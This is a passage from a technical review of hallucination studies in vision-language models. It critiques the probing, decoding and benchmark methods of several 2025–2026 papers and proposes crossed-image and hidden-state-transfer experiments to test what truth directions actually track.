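Zhang, Zhan and Wang studied errors about attributes, such as calling a denim jacket leather. They asked three models 10,791 questions about colors, materials and states that were absent, and compared the visual margin with the prior. The visual margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" with the real image, and the prior is the same difference with a gray image.

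The visual margin had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with errors, and the prior only 0.07 to 0.18. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the visual signal, and not the language prior, explains most false affirmations. But the visual margin is the model's answer. Since the correct answer is always "no", the model makes an error exactly when the margin is positive. For any number without ties, the rank correlation with whether it exceeds a threshold is

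$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share above the threshold. The models' error rates were 25.5%, 26.0% and 36.7%, which give correlations of 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835. These are exactly the values that Zhang and colleagues report, so the correlations contain no information beyond the error rates.

The weak correlation for the prior means that a model's lean with a gray image poorly predicts which attributes it will wrongly affirm. But the gray image also removes the scene, so this measure would miss expectations that depend on it. For example, a leather jacket may be especially likely on someone sitting on a motorcycle.

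Zhang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the prior from the margin, which reduced false affirmations of colors by 12 to 17 points. Their accuracy figures imply that correct affirmations also fell by 12 to 17 points. For materials, this correction had no effect on two of the three models. A trained probe at layer 28 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better. Its false-affirmation rate was 10.8 points lower, and it missed only 5.6 points more of the attributes. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about materials that does not fully reach the answer.

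### Can the image encoder see that an object is missing?

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether object errors begin in the image encoder or in the language model. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered incorrectly in the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, and compared CLIP's vector for each image with its vector for "A photo of a [object]". This comparison correctly classified 83% of the objects as present or absent. They conclude that the encoder can detect objects even when the model hallucinates.

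The result provides little evidence about invented objects. The reported precision of 83.7% and recall of 98.3% imply that about 82% of the objects were present, so most of these "hallucinations" were real objects that LLaVA had denied. Always answering "present" would have been right about 82% of the time. CLIP recognized only about 15% of the absent objects as absent. A different threshold might have raised that share, but the POPEv2 probes that detected masked dogs from the encoder's output are stronger evidence that absence can be read from that output.

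Ren and colleagues' second experiment compared LLaVA's output distributions with and without the image. The two were closer when the model's answer was wrong (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.11) than when it was right (0.28), which they attribute to language priors. Without the image, however, the model said "yes" to about 48% of the questions. If it was usually close to evenly split between "yes" and "no", any hesitant answer with the image would have a similar distribution, whatever caused the hesitation.

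The NoLan method subtracts the text-only logits $l_u$ from the ordinary logits $l_m$. The basic version uses $2l_m - l_u$, and a second version adjusts the correction's strength for each token. With the second version, LLaVA-1.5-7B's false affirmations of absent objects that often co-occur with those present fell from 14.8% to 9.1%, while its correct affirmations of present objects rose from 72.8% to 76.3%. A general shift towards "no" can't produce both changes. For InstructBLIP-7B, false affirmations fell from 27.3% to 9.5%, but correct ones also fell, from 79.0% to 74.3%.

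LLaVA's improvement may come partly from less random answers. The baseline samples each answer according to its probability, so a model that gives the right answer a 70% chance still gets it wrong 30% of the time. Doubling the logits alone would reduce that error rate to about 16%, without correcting for the prior. A comparison with greedy decoding would remove this advantage.

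## Which set of experiments would separate the explanations?

To separate the explanations, researchers need images in which presence, expectation and familiarity vary independently. They can build these images from a few scenes and objects and apply an existing probe without retraining it. They can also edit the model's hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether the model's answers change.

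### Building the images

A kettle fits in a kitchen and a traffic cone fits on a road under repair, but each is out of place in the other scene. Researchers make versions of both scenes with and without each object, and give the model the same sentence every time, such as "There is a kettle in the image." Each object is expected and present, expected and absent, unexpected and present, and unexpected and absent equally often. Researchers then measure the effect of expectation by comparing the scores for a kettle in the kitchen and a kettle on the road. The word is the same in both cases, so a difference in score can't come from how common kettles are.

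A statement works better than a yes/no question because it is true exactly when the object is present. Repeating the test with "There is no kettle in the image" would separate presence from truth, since only a truth score should reverse. The fixed wording also removes the object's position in the caption as a cue. The test wouldn't suit TruthPrInt or TruthLens, which score the state before the object's name.

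*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) came close to this kind of control. It probed vision-language models on pairs of examples with the same image and slightly reworded questions. But its labels came from comparing the model's answers with and without the image, so a probe could learn how the model reacts to a particular wording. In the crossed set, the label comes from how the researchers built the image, and people only check that the object is visible or gone.

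To test familiarity, researchers should make half of the objects rare. Rare objects are hard to match with common ones on expectation, because they are unlikely in almost every scene. A metronome is fairly likely on a piano, but few rare objects have a scene that suits them so well. Researchers would have to show people each scene with the object's area hidden, ask how likely the object is to be there, and keep only rare and common objects with similar ratings. Objects that are present should be equally easy to see in every condition, and every image should go through the same editing software, including those that keep the object.

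Li and colleagues used a quicker measure of expectation for ORIC, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the object's name. In their pilot, this score averaged 22.9 for absent objects that fit the scene and 20.8 for present objects that didn't. But they computed it on the whole image, so a present object affects its own score. Hiding the object first would make the score a closer measure of expectation. ORIC would still be a useful check on the edited images, since it has 1,000 questions about unexpected present objects and 1,000 about plausible absent ones, all in unedited photographs.

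### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the scores we would expect if a probe's direction tracked only one thing.

| Object | Presence | Expectation | Familiarity | Confidence | Labeler's habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, expected, common | High | High | High | High | High |
| Present, expected, rare | High | High | Low | Middle | Middle |
| Present, unexpected, common | High | Low | High | Middle | Middle |
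| Present, unexpected, rare | High | Low | Low | Middle | Middle |
| Absent, expected, common | Low | High | High | Middle | Low |
| Absent, expected, rare | Low | High | Low | Middle | Low |
| Absent, unexpected, common | Low | Low | High | Middle | Low |
| Absent, unexpected, rare | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The last two columns depend on assumptions. For the confidence column, the assumption is that the model is more likely to say "yes" when an object is visible, expected or common. For the labeler column, it is that the annotator sometimes leaves out unexpected and rare objects, though another annotator could have the opposite habit.

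Presence, expectation and familiarity each predict a distinct pattern. Confidence and the labeler's habits need separate measurements, because a direction that mixed presence with a little expectation and familiarity could produce much the same averages as either of them. To test for confidence, researchers can record the model's probability of "yes" for every item and compare present and absent objects at equal probability. To test for the labeler's habits, they can run the original labeling procedure on the new images. If a probe gives lower scores to kettles the procedure misses than to equally visible kettles it records, the probe has learned something about the procedure.

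### A worked example

Suppose a probe gives the following average scores. The numbers are invented, and the AUROCs are calculated for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| | Present | Absent | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Unexpected | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 0.84 |

Write $\bar s_{EP}$ for the average score of expected, present objects, $\bar s_{UA}$ for that of unexpected, absent ones, and so on. The effects are

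$$\text{presence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar s_{EP} - \bar s_{EA}) + (\bar s_{UP} - \bar s_{UA})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 1.4) = 1.1$$

$$\text{expectation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar s_{EP} - \bar s_{UP}) + (\bar s_{EA} - \bar s_{UA})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.2 + 1.8) = 1.5$$

$$\text{interaction} = (\bar s_{EP} - \bar s_{EA}) - (\bar s_{UP} - \bar s_{UA}) = 0.8 - 1.4 = -0.6$$

This probe tracks presence, because it ranks present objects above absent ones at both levels of expectation. But expectation affects the probe's score more than presence does. The negative interaction means the probe separates present from absent objects less well when they are expected, which is when models hallucinate most. The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the scores, so the two AUROCs, which depend only on ranks, are safer evidence of this weaker separation.

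On ordinary photographs the same probe would look excellent. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write the overall AUROC as a weighted average over the possible pairings of groups:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{g,h} \omega_{gh}\,\text{AUROC}_{gh}$$

Here $g$ is the expectation level of the present object in a pair, $h$ is that of the absent one, and $\omega_{gh}$ is the share of such pairs. If 90% of present objects are expected and 90% of absent ones are unexpected, then 81% of pairs contain an expected present object and an unexpected absent one. The probe ranks 97% of these pairs correctly, and its overall AUROC is 0.93. When all four groups are the same size, the AUROC is 0.73.

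The example also shows why the test needs both congruent and incongruent items. The average scores of the two congruent groups differ by 1.6 − (−1.0) = 2.6, which is the presence effect plus the expectation effect. The average scores of the two incongruent groups differ by 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is the presence effect minus the expectation effect. A researcher who tested only incongruent items would find an AUROC of 0.39 and might conclude that the probe ignores presence.

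The set doesn't have to be very large. With 100 present and 100 absent objects at one level of expectation, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04.

### DO-Bench, the nearest existing template

For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 124 scenes with an image generator. Each contains an out-of-place object, and they erased another object that would normally be there. They then varied two things separately.

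One variable is what they call the strength of the prior, which they change through the wording of the prompt while keeping the image the same. The model gets either a neutral question about the object or a question that follows a claim. For the out-of-place objects, the claim is that the image contains no such object, introduced by "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". With the neutral question, that makes four levels. The erased objects also get four levels, meant to push the model towards a false "yes".

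The other factor is the strength of the visual evidence. Under the neutral question, the model receives the full scene, a crop of the out-of-place object with its neighbors, or a crop of the object alone. Each scene yields 10 items, from four questions about each object plus the two crops, for a total of 1,240.

Two scores summarize the results. If $\text{FN}$ is the percentage of present objects that the model denies, and $A$ and $B$ are the areas under the error curves for present and absent objects as the claims get stronger (scaled so that 1 means always wrong), then

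$$\text{PerceptionAbility} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{FN}_{\text{cluster}} + \text{FN}_{\text{crop}}), \qquad \text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)\right)$$

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |

PerceptionAbility is a poor measure of perception because it counts only missed objects, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100. InstructBLIP-7B scores higher than GPT-5.2, but most of its "yes" answers across the benchmark are wrong. PriorRobust is harder to inflate this way, since a model that always gave the same answer would score 50. InstructBLIP and LLaVA score far below that, so they get both kinds of objects wrong most of the time.

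Wang and colleagues also varied the claims and the crops together for four InternVL2.5 models. Cropping reduced the share of missed objects at every strength of claim, and the curves across claim strengths were roughly parallel for most of the models. They conclude that the effects of claims and crops are approximately separable. A crossed design needs this kind of analysis, but theirs covers only objects that are present in the image.

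DO-Bench has three limitations for studying truth directions. It scores answers, not hidden states. Its "prior" is a claim in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues measure how much a model defers to the user more than how much it relies on the scene. It also has only the two incongruent groups, which give the difference between the presence and expectation effects but not the size of each.

The missing groups would be easy to add. The images from before the erasure show the expected objects in place. Asking about an out-of-place object from another scene would usually supply one that is both unexpected and absent. Most of the models are open, so researchers could record their hidden states for all four groups. With 124 items in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 would be about 0.03.

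### Probes trained on random labels

A flexible probe can score well by memorizing its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on an early language model, ELMo, to predict each word's part of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe could learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

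| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing words. A similar control for objects would label every mention of "fork" as real and every mention of "handbag" as invented, whatever the images show. This control would be especially informative for TruthPrInt's detector, which has over a hundred times as many parameters as training examples.

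This control cannot detect a probe that relies on expectation. Whether a fork is expected depends on the scene, but random labels for object names are unrelated to it. A probe that tracked only expectation would do well on real labels from ordinary photographs and badly on the random ones, so it would appear highly selective.

A better control would be to shuffle the real labels among items whose objects are equally expected. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that expected objects are usually present, but not which ones are present. If a probe trained on the real labels does no better, it has learned only how expected the objects are. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle to control for position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes trained on real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained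 on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

Selectivity is also a debatable measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random word labels reward memorization and don't resemble a real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74% on random labels and so appeared the least selective, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's score, but it doesn't show that the information is missing from the hidden states.

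### Training on the incongruent items

Researchers can also train a new probe on incongruent items alone and test it on congruent ones. In the training data, present objects are always unexpected and absent objects are always expected. The probe can fit these labels by learning presence or by learning expectation with the sign reversed. If it learned reversed expectation, its AUROC on congruent items will be well below 0.5.

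Li and Kim (2026) did this for grammar in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. When they tested these probes on other sentences, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 language models. This is strong evidence that the probes were not just detecting probable text. A similar result for images would show that what an image contains can be decoded separately from what is expected in it, but not what an existing probe trained on ordinary captions has learned.

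### Erasing expectation

Another option is to remove expectation from the hidden states and see how much of a probe's performance remains. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for this. The method relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. To equalize the averages with the smallest possible change, it computes

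$$r(h) = h - W^{+} Q\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $Q$ picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. A version for continuous values would let researchers use graded ratings of expectation instead of yes-or-no labels.

Erasing any information might damage a model, so the paper compares the method with removing a random subspace of the same size. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces left the loss at 0.69.

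Erasure is risky when the concept is correlated with the one that researchers want to keep. Suppose 90% of expected objects are present and only 10% of unexpected ones are. A perfect presence score, $s = P$, then averages 0.8 for expected objects and −0.8 for unexpected ones. Since erasure must make these averages equal, the score could become

$$s = P - 0.8E$$

The gap between expected, present objects and unexpected, absent ones would shrink from 2 to 0.4. A researcher might see the probe perform far worse on ordinary photographs and wrongly conclude that it had been tracking expectation, when it had tracked only presence.

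He and colleagues prove a general version of this result and measure its effect in a collection of chest X-rays, where 88% of the images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.77. When they instead erased the tube separately within each diagnosis group, the probe had an AUROC of 0.865, and the tube was about as detectable as before.

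For truth directions, it would be best to fit the erasure on the crossed images, where presence and expectation are uncorrelated, and then apply it to hidden states from ordinary captions. The drop in the existing probe's AUROC would estimate how much the probe relies on expectation, but only roughly, because the theorem guarantees erasure only on the data used to fit it and only against linear probes. In photographs of faces, attackers that could use a neural network still recovered the erased attributes with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

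### Steering on the incongruent items

The incongruent items also seem well suited to testing steering. If a model misses a train in an office, adding the truth direction should change its answer to "yes". Subtracting the direction should change its answer to "no" if it reports a ball that isn't there. But a direction that encoded only expectation, or only a tendency to answer "yes", could produce the same changes.

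Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) demonstrate this problem in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They used short logical arguments that varied independently in whether the conclusion followed from the premises and whether it was true in the real world. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly for 98% to 100% of the arguments that were valid with true conclusions or invalid with false ones. It was correct for only 61% of valid arguments with false conclusions and 68% of invalid arguments with true ones.

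Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed one direction for validity and another for plausibility. The two were fairly similar, with cosines of 0.48 to 0.64, and each could change the model's judgments about the other property. A direction that can steer validity judgments therefore doesn't necessarily encode validity. The researchers defined both directions by the model's own answers, so some of the similarity may come from the answer the model was about to give.

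A better edit would transfer only the value along the direction from one image to another. Let $h_p$ and $h_a$ be the hidden states for two versions of the same kitchen, with and without the kettle, and let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The edited state for the image without the kettle is

$$h_a' = h_a + \left[(h_p - h_a) \cdot w\right] w$$

Here the images determine the size and sign of the edit, whereas the researcher chooses both in ordinary steering. If the model uses presence information along $w$, the transfer should make it more likely to accept the statement about the kettle, both in the kitchen and on the road. Researchers could then transfer the value between a kitchen image and a road image that both lack a kettle. If that changes the answer by a similar amount, $w$ carries expectation too. Huang recommends edits of the same size in random directions as a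 control for general disruption.

### Which two tests would rule out the most?

The most informative pair of experiments would be the crossed images and the transfer along the probe's direction. The probe should be trained on ordinary captions and then left unchanged, because the question is what existing truth directions track. An AUROC well above 0.5 at both levels of expectation, for both rare and common objects, would rule out a score based only on expectation or familiarity. Agreement with an automatic labeler couldn't produce that result either, because the labels come from how the images were made. The transfer would then show whether the model uses the information.

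Confidence would be the hardest explanation to rule out, because the value along $w$ may reflect the answer the model is about to give. Comparing items to which the model assigns the same probability of "yes" would reduce this problem, but it requires many cases where the model wrongly answers "yes", and the strongest current models may make too few of these errors in simple scenes.
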